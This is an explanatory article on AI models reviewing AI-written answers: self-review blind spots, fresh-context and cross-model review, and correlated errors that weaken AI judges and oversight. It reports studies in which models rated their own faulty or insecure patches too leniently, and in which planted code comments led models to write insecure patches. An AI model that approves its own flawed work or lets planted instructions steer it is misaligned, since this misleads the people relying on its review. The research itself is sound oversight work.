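The example optimistically assumes that the reviewer catches the same share of errors from both author models. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that stronger models make errors that are harder to catch. As a reviewer, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68 per cent of wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 per cent of those by Qwen3-32B. Strong models tend to build a consistent argument on an early mistake, without the contradictions often found in weak models' solutions.

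With a catch rate of 0.17, revision would lower the 98 per cent author's accuracy by 1.8 points instead of 1.4. Reviewers also raise somewhat fewer false alarms about strong authors, which would reduce this loss. But even if the false-alarm rate fell to 2 per cent, the author would still lose 0.2 points.

A stronger model's errors may also be harder to repair. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The chance of spoiling a right answer depends on what the revising model receives. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, and 100 when it also received material written by another model, Mistral. Anyone using the formula therefore has to measure the rates with the same author model, instructions and questions they intend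 to apply it to.

### Rejecting answers and trying again

Instead of revising a flagged answer, a system can discard it and have the author answer again from scratch, until the reviewer accepts an answer. The reviewer then works as a filter. It accepts a share 1 − f of right answers and a share 1 − c of wrong ones, so the share of accepted answers that are right, called the precision, is

precision = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

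Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define verifier gain as this precision minus the author's accuracy. They count an accepted answer as a "positive". Their true positive rate is therefore 1 − f, and their false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the reviewer accepts, is 1 − c. Subtracting p and simplifying gives

verifier gain = p(1 − p)(c − f) / A

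where A is the share of answers that the reviewer accepts, the bottom line of the first formula. For the author that is right 90 per cent of the time, precision is 0.81/0.85, or 95.3 per cent, a gain of 5.3 points. For the 98 per cent author it is 0.882/0.890, or 99.1 per cent, a gain of 1.1 points.

The gain is positive whenever c is greater than f. There is no break-even accuracy, so a reviewer that lowers a strong author's accuracy through revision can still raise it as a filter. This is because a false alarm now does little harm. The author answers again, and an author that is right 98 per cent of the time will probably be right again. In the revision formula, resampling has r = 0.991 and d = 0.009 for this author, compared with 0.5 and 0.2 before.

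These figures are a limit that a system approaches as it allows more attempts. Lu and colleagues measured verifier gain across 37 models and checked it against actual resampling with 144 pairs of authors and reviewers. Verifier gain predicted the improvement better with up to ten attempts than with three.

### When the author never gets the question right

A repair rate of 99 per cent should arouse suspicion. Lu and colleagues state the underlying assumption that the author has some chance of answering correctly. The calculation above also assumes that this chance is the same for every question.

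A stable false belief violates both assumptions. Suppose the 90 per cent author always answers 900 of the 1,000 questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other 100. When the reviewer rejects a wrong answer, the author gives it again, and because the reviewer accepts wrong answers 40 per cent of the time, it eventually accepts this one. Final accuracy stays at 90 per cent, whereas the formula gives a gain of 5.3 points. If half of the errors are stable and the rest are spread evenly over the other questions, the gain is 2.7 points. If the reviewer rejects the same wrong answer every time, the system never finishes unless someone limits the number of attempts.

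Most real cases lie between these extremes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. The tests act as the reviewer and miss some faults. In a simple model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, 58 per cent of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. The chance of a correct program is 87 per cent on an easy task and 13 per cent on a hard one. The tests catch 75 per cent of faulty programs and never reject a correct one.

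On average this author is right 56 per cent of the time, and the precision formula predicts 84 per cent after filtering. Calculating the results for easy and hard tasks separately gives only 72 per cent, because each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. One rejection raises that probability from 42 to 83 per cent. About 16 per cent of the programs accepted at the first attempt are faulty, compared with 42 per cent of those accepted at the second.

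Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating the gain for each question before averaging, so a question that the author model always gets wrong adds nothing. Extra attempts at such questions are wasted, and with a careless reviewer they do harm. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) tried to improve results on hard problems by directing attempts to the questions most likely to yield a solution. The benefit almost disappeared once the checker accepted 5 per cent of wrong answers, because right answers were so rare.

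### Four uses of a verdict

A system can also withhold a flagged answer or pass it to a person. The table compares all four options for the reviewer in the example, again with 1,000 questions. Its figures rest on the assumptions that the person always finds the right answer and that resampling works as well as the formula predicts.

| What happens to flagged answers | Author with p = 0.90 | Author with p = 0.98 |
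|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no review) | 900 right, 100 wrong | 980 right, 20 wrong |
| Revise | 912 right, 88 wrong | 966 right, 34 wrong |
| Resample | 953 right, 47 wrong | 991 right, 9 wrong |
| Withhold | 810 right, 40 wrong, 150 unanswered | 882 right, 8 wrong, 110 unanswered |
| Pass to a person | 960 right, 40 wrong, 150 checks | 992 right, 8 wrong, 110 checks |

The best choice depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a missing one. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a missing answer 0, and a wrong answer −K, as in the scoring rules that Kalai and colleagues proposed.

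Withholding flagged answers is better than doing nothing when their total value is negative. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −K, the first author's flagged answers are worth 90 − 60K, so withholding them helps when K is above 1.5. The second author's are worth 98 − 12K, so the threshold is about 8.2. Withholding also works on stable false beliefs, provided the reviewer catches them, because the author doesn't have to produce a better answer.

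Resampling suits errors that vary from one attempt to the next. When it works as the formula predicts, it beats withholding unless K exceeds about 20 for the first author or 110 for the second. It also adds little computation, since the first author needs only 1.18 attempts per question on average. But when all the errors are stable, resampling leaves the first author's accuracy at 90 per cent, and withholding is better from K = 1.5 upwards. A high K also limits the number of attempts worth making. In the model of Stroebl and colleagues, the best number is two when K is 1, one when K is 2, and none when K is 10.

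Revision has one advantage over resampling: the reviewer can supply something the author lacked. An objection that gives Hillary Clinton's birthplace as Chicago might repair an answer that the author would otherwise keep repeating. Revision suits a weak author whose users need an answer to every question and for whom a spoiled answer is no worse than an unrepaired one. For other cases, Zhang's version of the formula multiplies the losses by a weight λ and subtracts a term for the extra computation. Without that term, the net benefit of revision in the first column is 30 − 18λ, which becomes negative when spoiling a right answer matters more than about 1.7 times as much as repairing a wrong one.

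A person is better than no answer whenever a check costs less than a right answer is worth. The number of checks depends mainly on false alarms, especially when errors are rare. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, studied this with made-up references in scientific papers, which some conferences now screen for automatically. They take 2 per cent as a realistic share of bad references, the same error rate as in the second column. (They call a flag a "positive", so their false positive rate is f, whereas for Lu and colleagues it is 1 − c.)

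Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, caught 48 per cent of the bad references and flagged 5 per cent of the good ones. Out of 1,000 references, it would flag about 59, of which ten would be bad. About 16 per cent of its flags would therefore be correct, the highest share for any independent checker. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91 per cent of the bad references but flagged 15 per cent of the good ones, so it would flag 169, of which 18 would be bad. Finding each additional bad reference would require people to check about 13 more flags. That may be worthwhile if missing a bad reference has serious consequences and people have time for the checks.

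The workload is also hard to predict from a single test. On a sample of 150 references, rewording the instructions changed the same model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. GPT-5.1 flagged 41 per cent of good references in the main test, but 76 per cent when the papers were newer than its training data.

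## Does the same model review its work better in a fresh conversation?

A model instance in a new conversation has the same weights as the one that wrote the answer, so it can catch more errors only if something in the old conversation made them harder to catch. People often attribute this to attachment, meaning that the model defends what it has already written. Experimenters can test this idea by showing a model the same error twice, once as its own words and once as someone else's.

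### The same error in two places

Chat software labels each message as the user's or the model's, and an experimenter can write text under either label. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts identical errors under both. In one version, the model's reply to a question about 1 + 1 already contains "The answer is 3", and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes a new reply. If the model reaches 2 only in the second version, its failure in the first can't be due to a lack of knowledge.

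Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Claude Sonnet 4, for example, solved 97.4 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems when the error was in the user's message, and 65.5 per cent when it was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot on this set is therefore 1 − 65.5/97.4, or about 33 per cent.

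The main test covered 14 open models without a separate reasoning stage, and their blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent. The table gives the models' average accuracy on 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems and 448 harder problems. The errors in the harder problems came from real model output, and the errors in the other two sets were made for the test.

| Where the error appears | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
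|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| In the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Adding the single word "Wait" after the error, and letting the model continue, reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. So the old context doesn't prevent correction, and most of the gap closes without a new instance. (Users of ordinary chatbots can't insert a word into the model's reply, but developers often can.)

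Tsui traces the blind spot to post-training. Words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", are rare in the example replies that developers commonly use for fine-tuning. The typical example contained none in five such datasets, compared with 30 in one large dataset written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two reduced its blind spot by 76.0 per cent. Almost none of the examples were about mathematics, so the model probably learned to correct itself rather than learning the answers to the test.

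Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own reply. The 64.5 per cent figure therefore applies to a kind of model that many users no longer rely on for hard questions.

The test also differs from a review that a user would ask for, because nobody asks the model to check its own reply. The model may simply stop writing when the error is in that reply, but it has to respond when the error is in the user's message. Some of the gap may come from this difference, and Tsui notes that the design can't separate the effect of a message's label from that of its position in the conversation. However, asking the model to check doesn't always close the gap. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) included such a request in every version of a similar test in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, and models still rejected a wrong claim more often when it came from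 outside their own reasoning.

### How a model rates its own code

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked for a review in every condition. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on several tasks. In one task, the models wrote patches (changes to existing code) for real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark. The models rated how likely each patch was to be correct, and the benchmark's tests then checked whether it worked.

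The model rated patches in three settings. In the fresh context, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the second setting, it appeared as the model's previous turn, and the user asked for a rating. In the third, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

The researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings score 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1.

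AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold a user sets for rejecting patches, so it doesn't determine the catch rate. The last column of the table gives a rough conversion from AUROC to catch rate. It assumes that the ratings of working and faulty patches follow bell curves of equal width, and that the threshold wrongly rejects 5 per cent of working patches.

| Where the patch appears | AUROC | Approximate catch rate |
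|---|---|---|
| User's message in a fresh context | 0.99 | 95% |
| Model's previous turn | 0.92 | 63% |
| Same turn as the rating | 0.89 | 54% |

On these assumptions, the reviewer misses about one in 20 faulty patches in a fresh context, and almost half when it rates a patch in the turn that produced it. The model's ratings in its own turns were higher, and they rose more for faulty patches than for working ones. A stricter passing mark would not fully fix the problem, because the two groups of ratings overlap more.

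The bias can also change decisions. In another task, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work.

Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written the patch, or that another model had, barely changed its ratings, so the bias doesn't seem to come from the model believing the work is its own. The average ratings of insecure patches typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The model was more lenient when the patch was in its own turn, and most lenient when it had actually written the patch. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, its AUROC was 0.99 even with the patches placed in its own previous turn. A developer who tests a reviewer on other models' work could therefore miss the problem.

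Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before it rated the security of code had no consistent effect on the bias. This is consistent with the small blind spots that Tsui found in reasoning models, because a model that often corrects itself while writing can still rate the finished work too highly.

The evidence for ordinary questions is weaker. Models rated a multiple-choice option higher after choosing it. With open-ended questions, the bias was modest and did not always appear. Khullar and colleagues used fairly simple prompts and short conversations, so the size of the bias in a long working session is unknown.

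### The old answer still influences the new instance

A new conversation removes the model's earlier turns, but a reviewer usually still has to read the answer. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) tested how much of a model's resistance to correction comes from the text itself. Qwen3.5-27B answered multiple-choice questions that it got right only some of the time. It then received a note from "another participant" naming an answer.

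When the model's first answer was wrong and the note was right, the model ended on the right answer 80.2 per cent of the time if it saw only the question and the note, but only 23.3 per cent of the time if it also saw its earlier reasoning and answer. Seeing the earlier text made the model less likely to correct itself even without a note. After allowing for that, the earlier text still reduced the note's effect by about 40 percentage points. Adding an explanation to the note brought the correction rate back up to 71.4 per cent.

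Ni also tested the opposite case, in which the first answer was right and the note was wrong. Here the earlier reasoning helped the model resist the note, reducing its effect by 22.3 points when the reasoning appeared as the model's own turn and by 22.2 points when it appeared as another participant's solution. The reasoning had about the same effect whoever was shown as its author, though Ni tested only one model and couldn't rule out a difference of about five points between the two presentations. But pasting the original reasoning into a new conversation along with the answer may preserve much of the model's resistance to changing that answer.

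Removing a model's earlier replies can work about as well as correcting them. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested models on questions about videos, with clues arriving over several turns. For three models, including GPT-4.1, deleting or masking their earlier replies gave accuracy comparable to having a user point out which replies were wrong. Unlike correcting the replies, deleting them doesn't require the user to know the right answer.

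A wrong answer can mislead a model even if it comes from somewhere else. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven reasoning models problems with one or two wrong solutions, taken from the three open models that did best on each task. The prompt told the models to check each solution before writing their own, but most open models still lost roughly 10 to 20 points of accuracy on competition mathematics. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9 to 17.5 per cent on one set of problems.

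Stronger models were less affected by one wrong solution in the prompt. GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points on any of the four mathematics sets, and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about 4. Each set contained only 10 to 21 problems, so these estimates are imprecise.

Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not solve the problem. In a number puzzle, their new attempts were still structurally closer to the wrong solution than attempts made without seeing it. A reviewer can therefore correctly reject an answer and still repeat part of its mistake when writing a replacement.

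Hudes (2026), in *Escalate on Failure*, found at most a small benefit from clearing the conversation between attempts at programming exercises. A model made four quick attempts and then, if its code still failed the tests, up to four more with reasoning switched on. It solved 222 and 219 of 225 exercises in two runs that started the second stage in a fresh conversation, and 215 to 217 in three runs that kept the old one. When reasoning was switched on after two quick attempts instead, the results overlapped, with 222 and 219 solved in a fresh conversation and 220 and 216 in the old one. In all these runs, the model had test results showing that its code had failed, whereas a reviewer normally has to find out whether an answer is wrong.

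These results favour the stricter form of fresh-context review, in which the new instance receives only the question and so can't be misled by the original answer. However, it can't identify faulty steps in that answer, and when the two answers differ, someone still has to decide which is right.

### Reviewing whole documents

The experiments so far isolate one influence at a time. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) instead compared ways people might actually ask for a review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. One program counted Saturdays as business days, and one script credited OpenAI with a technical standard that Anthropic created.

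The same model then looked for errors under four conditions, with three runs of each. A heuristic program matched its findings to the list of planted errors by location and wording. The results are averages over the pieces of work.

| Type of review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
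| Fresh conversation, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Precision here means the share of reported problems that match a planted error. (In the previous section it meant the share of accepted answers that were right.) Recall is the reviewer's catch rate on the planted errors. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

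If a reviewer reports four problems and two of them match planted errors, its precision is 50 per cent. If the work contains five planted errors, its recall is 40 per cent and its F1 is about 44 per cent. F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high, so a reviewer can't score well by reporting everything or by reporting only a single finding it is confident about.

The fresh review clearly beat the second review in the same conversation (p = 0.004, after adjusting for several comparisons). It led a first review in the same conversation by only 1.5 points, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.26).

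#### Why the result changed

The first version of the paper reported that fresh review beat all three alternatives. Song had based the statistical tests on the first run alone, in which fresh review scored 37.2 per cent. In the other two runs it scored 25.0 and 23.7 per cent, and another condition scored highest each time.

Song later excluded one same-conversation run because its descriptions of findings might not have been genuine model output. Song had found 92 per cent of them word for word in the script that created the results files. The run had scored 19.4 per cent, well below the other two first-review runs, so including it had made fresh review look better by comparison. If Song had kept the run, fresh review's lead over a first review in the same conversation would still have been statistically significant.

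The remaining records may have problems too, because they don't include the model's raw output. The reviews of the Korean work were also in different languages, Korean in the old conversation and English in the new one. English may have helped the model reason, but it may also have lowered its score, because a program matched findings to errors by looking for shared keywords in a Korean list.

The surviving result may have more to do with repeating a review than with starting afresh. In the same conversation, the second review had lower precision than the first and didn't find more errors. The model could read its first review while writing the second, so it may have left out problems it had already reported. Song did not track individual errors from one review to the next, so we can't tell from the data whether this happened. A better comparison would count how many errors each kind of second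 review found that the first had missed.

In all four conditions, the model missed more than 70 per cent of the planted errors. Ignorance is unlikely to explain most of these misses, since the reviewing model, Claude Opus 4.6, had also produced the errors. A second review in another new conversation finds some of what the first missed. In Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a follow-up about other models as reviewers, two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7 per cent of the errors.

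### Errors that the new instance shares

Planted errors are useful for measuring a model's bias toward its own answers because the model can often produce the correct answer. They are a poor guide to how many of its own errors the model would catch, since some of those come from facts it learned wrongly or never learned.

Tsui therefore also collected errors that three small models, with 7 or 8 billion weights, had actually made. When these errors appeared in a user's message, the models reached the right answer only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of the time. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 5.3 per cent of its errors and Llama 3.1 8B corrected 10.8 per cent. Some of these corrections may have been lucky second attempts.

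If an author model answers 95 per cent of questions correctly, and review corrects 10 per cent of the wrong answers, then review lowers the model's accuracy overall if it also changes more than one in 190 of the right answers to wrong ones.

Stronger models may do better than these figures suggest. The figures also count only errors that the model corrected, so a reviewer that only has to flag errors could catch more. The AUROC of 0.99 for code in a fresh context shows that a model can be very good at detecting its own errors. But code may be unusually easy to check, because a careful reader can often tell from the code itself whether it will run correctly. A reader can't tell that "Hillary Clinton was born in New York" is false from the sentence alone.

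If the new instance agrees with the old one, both may be applying the same mistaken idea. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how often models agree with themselves. They asked each of ten models to produce something with a stated property, then called the same model again to judge whether it did. For example, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve the new question. The study covered 3,951 such tests on 491 concepts.

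Some tests are easier to pass by guessing than others, so the researchers adjusted the agreement rate for chance:

adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement of 90 per cent on a yes/no judgment, where chance gives 50 per cent, therefore becomes 0.8. The average was 0.89 when models judged a single example they had given of a concept, but 0.60 when they judged a list of examples, so models sometimes reject their own work. Repeating the same test gave the most common result about 92 per cent of the time, which means chance variation explains some of these rejections, but probably not all.

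The researchers compared these agreement scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the mistakes, even after allowing for their accuracy on medical exam questions. An increase of 0.1 in adjusted agreement was associated with about 12 per cent higher odds of repeating a mistake.

This doesn't show that agreement causes mistakes. The pattern comes from comparing only ten models, and it disappeared when the researchers compared different concepts within the same model. It was also much weaker without one test, in which a model gives an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. A general tendency to approve could produce both high agreement and repeated mistakes, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate approval from consistency.

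A fresh conversation removes the earlier turns that make a model more likely to repeat its first answer. This helps most when the model already has the knowledge to correct the error. It doesn't fix errors that the model makes consistently across conversations, so agreement between two instances of the same model is weak evidence that an answer is right.

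## Does a different model catch what the first one misses?

A model from another developer has different weights, so it may have correctly learned a fact that the author model got wrong. It could then reject an error that every instance of the author model would repeat. But this works only if the two models make different mistakes and the reviewer can tell right answers from wrong ones. Most experiments on cross-model review change both the reviewer's independence and its ability, so it is hard to tell which change produced the result.

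### Reviewers from the same family and from other families

Lu and colleagues, who proposed verifier gain, made the broadest comparison. They tested 37 open models from seven families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen3, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. The models answered questions from nine benchmarks, including competition mathematics, Sudoku, everyday knowledge and graduate-level science. Reviewer models then read a question and an answer, reasoned in writing, and judged the answer correct or incorrect.

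Gains were largest when reviewers checked answers from other model families, smaller when they checked other models in their own family, and smallest when they checked their own answers. The pattern was clearest in the reasoning models, which gained almost nothing from self-review.

The main problem was that reviewers accepted wrong answers. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Lu and colleagues also found that reviewers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

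Their explanation for the reasoning models is that these models already check themselves while solving a problem, and a second check by the same weights is less likely to find an error that survived the first. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96 per cent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 per cent of those from the DeepSeek models, but only 1 to 2 per cent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The explanation is plausible, but counting phrases doesn't show whether the checks caught anything.

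Part of the ordering may arise because the authors differ in accuracy. A strong model that reviews itself checks a strong author, while many of the authors it reviews from other families are weaker. Weaker authors leave more errors to remove, and Zhou and colleagues found that their errors are easier to catch. Even with fixed rates, the reviewer's verifier gain in the earlier worked example would rise from 5.3 points for an author that is right 90 per cent of the time to 17.1 points for one that is right 60 per cent of the time. A cleaner test would have equally able reviewers from inside and outside the author's family check the same answers.

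The study's family labels are also imprecise. Its four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, but a Qwen model that reviews them still counts as an outside reviewer. This probably makes the benefit of an outside reviewer look smaller than it is.

Gains also varied by type of question, and were largest in mathematics, Sudoku and a logic puzzle called 3SAT. Checking a completed Sudoku grid takes much less work than filling it in, so a reviewer can reject a wrong solution to a puzzle it could not have solved. Gains were smaller on questions that depend on knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Cross-model review therefore seems to help least with the factual errors that people most often call hallucinations.

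### An outside model or a fresh instance

In October 2026, Song compared outside models with a fresh instance of the model that wrote the work. The study reused the 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, with their 150 planted errors, and added reviews by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models, for a total of 900 review sessions including Claude's earlier ones. The table compares the reviewers when they saw only the work, without the request that produced it.

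| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh instance | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

None of the outside models differed significantly from the fresh Claude instance in F1. GPT-5.4 found more of the planted errors, but a larger share of the problems it reported didn't match any planted error.

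Combining reviewers made a bigger difference. In the first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7 per cent. Two fresh Claude reviews together found 64, or 42.7 per cent. The 14-point difference is statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0 points).

Claude and GPT-5.4 still found more of the same errors than independent reviewers would. If their chances of finding each error had been independent, they would have had about 24 errors in common and found about 96 between them. Adding a third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the combined share of errors found only from 56.7 to 58.0 per cent.

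#### Ability or independence?

The mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces where this comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Replacing both Claude reviews with GPT-5.4 reviews therefore achieves roughly 10 points of the mixed pair's 14-point gain.

GPT-5.4 may have done better because it is good at finding errors, or because it had not written the work. Song's experiment can't separate these explanations, since Claude wrote everything and there was only one outside model at each level of reviewer ability. A better experiment would also have GPT-5.4 write some of the work and Claude review it. Each model should then do better on the other's work than on its own if not having written the work matters most, whereas the same model should be the better reviewer of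 both if ability matters most.

Independence alone was not enough. All three outside models were equally independent of the work, but when they also saw the original request, their F1 scores ranged from 24.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 32.3 per cent for GPT-5.4.

The best reviewer also seemed to depend on the kind of work. On code, the fresh Claude instance scored 40.7 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 29.8 per cent with the same instructions. On technical tutorials, Claude scored 24.5 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 40.7 per cent. Song did not test these differences for significance, and each is based on only ten pieces of work.

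Outside reviewers also raised false alarms that seemed to come from gaps in their own knowledge. A keyword search put 187 of the 1,995 reported problems that matched no planted error in this category. In 136 of these, the reviewer appeared to claim that a feature or tool related to the author model didn't exist. A model whose training data is older than the author model's could easily make this mistake about anything recent.

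The size of the benefit is uncertain. The headline comparison uses the first run, in which Claude found 56 errors, compared with 37 and 29 in the other two. Depending on the runs used, mixed pairs found between 44.7 and 56.7 per cent of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0 and 42.7 per cent. GPT-5.4 might also have had access to the answers, because it worked in a coding tool that could read files in its folder, and Song has no record of which folder that was. None of GPT-5.4's reports mentions the answers.

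#### Evidence from real errors

Song also reanalysed published results on 649 wrong responses that GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B had actually produced. Having Claude 3 Opus do one of the two reviews, rather than having the model that wrote the response do both, raised the share of errors caught by only 0.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. These models are now very old, and the reviewers only had to say whether a response contained an error.

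A small test on news articles was more favourable. Claude had analysed the claims in 12 articles, and fact-checkers' reports provided a list of 43 errors. Three fresh Claude reviews per article together found 55.8 per cent of the errors, three GPT-5.4 reviews found 76.7 per cent, and all six found 86.0 per cent. Some of the increase from 76.7 to 86.0 per cent comes from having six reviews instead of three.

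In April 2026, GitHub added cross-model review to its coding assistant with a feature called Rubber Duck (GitHub, 2026). When Claude does the programming, a GPT model criticises its plans and code. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, GitHub reported that adding GPT-5.4 as a reviewer closed 74.7 per cent of the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, the reviewer noticed that a proposed scheduler would start and immediately exit without running any jobs. But GitHub reported no comparison with a second Claude instance as reviewer, so the gain may come partly from having any review. In May, GitHub added the reverse arrangement, with Claude reviewing GPT's work.

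### How often different models make the same mistake

Two models with different weights can still give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both answered wrongly.

On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with answers from 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time. Random choices among the wrong options would agree 33 per cent of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42.3 and 12.7 per cent.

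Two models were more likely to agree on a wrong answer if they came from the same company. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where known, design and size. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they chose the same option 99.87 per cent of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

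Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, since some wrong options are more tempting than others to any reader. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the figures for accurate models. If the key is wrong and two models both give the correct answer, the test counts them as making the same error.

#### What shared errors do to a judge

Kim and colleagues also studied what happens when one model judges others by using its own answers as the answer key. The judge then approves a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one.

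Suppose a judge model is right on 80 of 100 questions and an author model on 70. Both are right on 65 and both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on 9 of those 15 (60 per cent), the judge approves 74 answers, 65 right and 9 wrong. It overstates the author's accuracy by 4 points and catches 21 of the author's 30 errors. If they gave the same wrong answer on only 5 of the 15, the judge would approve 70 answers and catch 25 errors.

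A judge tends to underrate a model that is more accurate than itself, because it rejects right answers that differ from its own wrong ones. In the leaderboard data, Kim and colleagues found that judges underrated more accurate models and overrated less accurate ones, especially those from the judge's own company.

A judge normally reads an answer and evaluates it, which might expose errors that a comparison with the judge's own answer would miss. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this more realistic arrangement in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Nine judges decided, without an answer key, whether written answers from 39 models were correct. The researchers compared these verdicts with how similar each judge was to the model that wrote the answer. They measured similarity with CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which adjusts for chance with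 the same formula that Mancoridis and Hitzig used.

In CAPA, observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 81 per cent of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, their CAPA is about 0.46.

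Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because the judges were fairly capable and the models most similar to them tended to be more accurate. But after controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

In one example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51 per cent. The judge overestimated both models' accuracy and ranked them in the wrong order.

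Goel and colleagues then divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. If that trend continues, a reviewer from another developer will be least independent when both models are highly capable. The study doesn't prove that similarity causes lenient judging, because nobody has a reliable way to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

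### Shared errors in newer models

Models from 2026 still share errors. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent). All 18 models tested on a set of 63 hard programming problems failed the same 5.

When Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions with a list of options, at least one model answered each question correctly, but without the options every model failed on ten of the questions (12.7 per cent). With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model will often guess right. People seldom give a chatbot a list of options, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often all models fail on the same question.

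On these questions, no other model would have given the right answer on its first attempt, though a reviewer might still have flagged a wrong answer. The question counts are small, and a few of the failures may be due to errors in the answer key or the grading.

Models from different developers shared only slightly fewer errors than models from the same developer. Chen measured the correlation between errors in a group of 15 models. The correlation is 1 if two models fail on exactly the same questions and 0 if their failures are unrelated. On a mixture of easier questions, it averaged 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different ones. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

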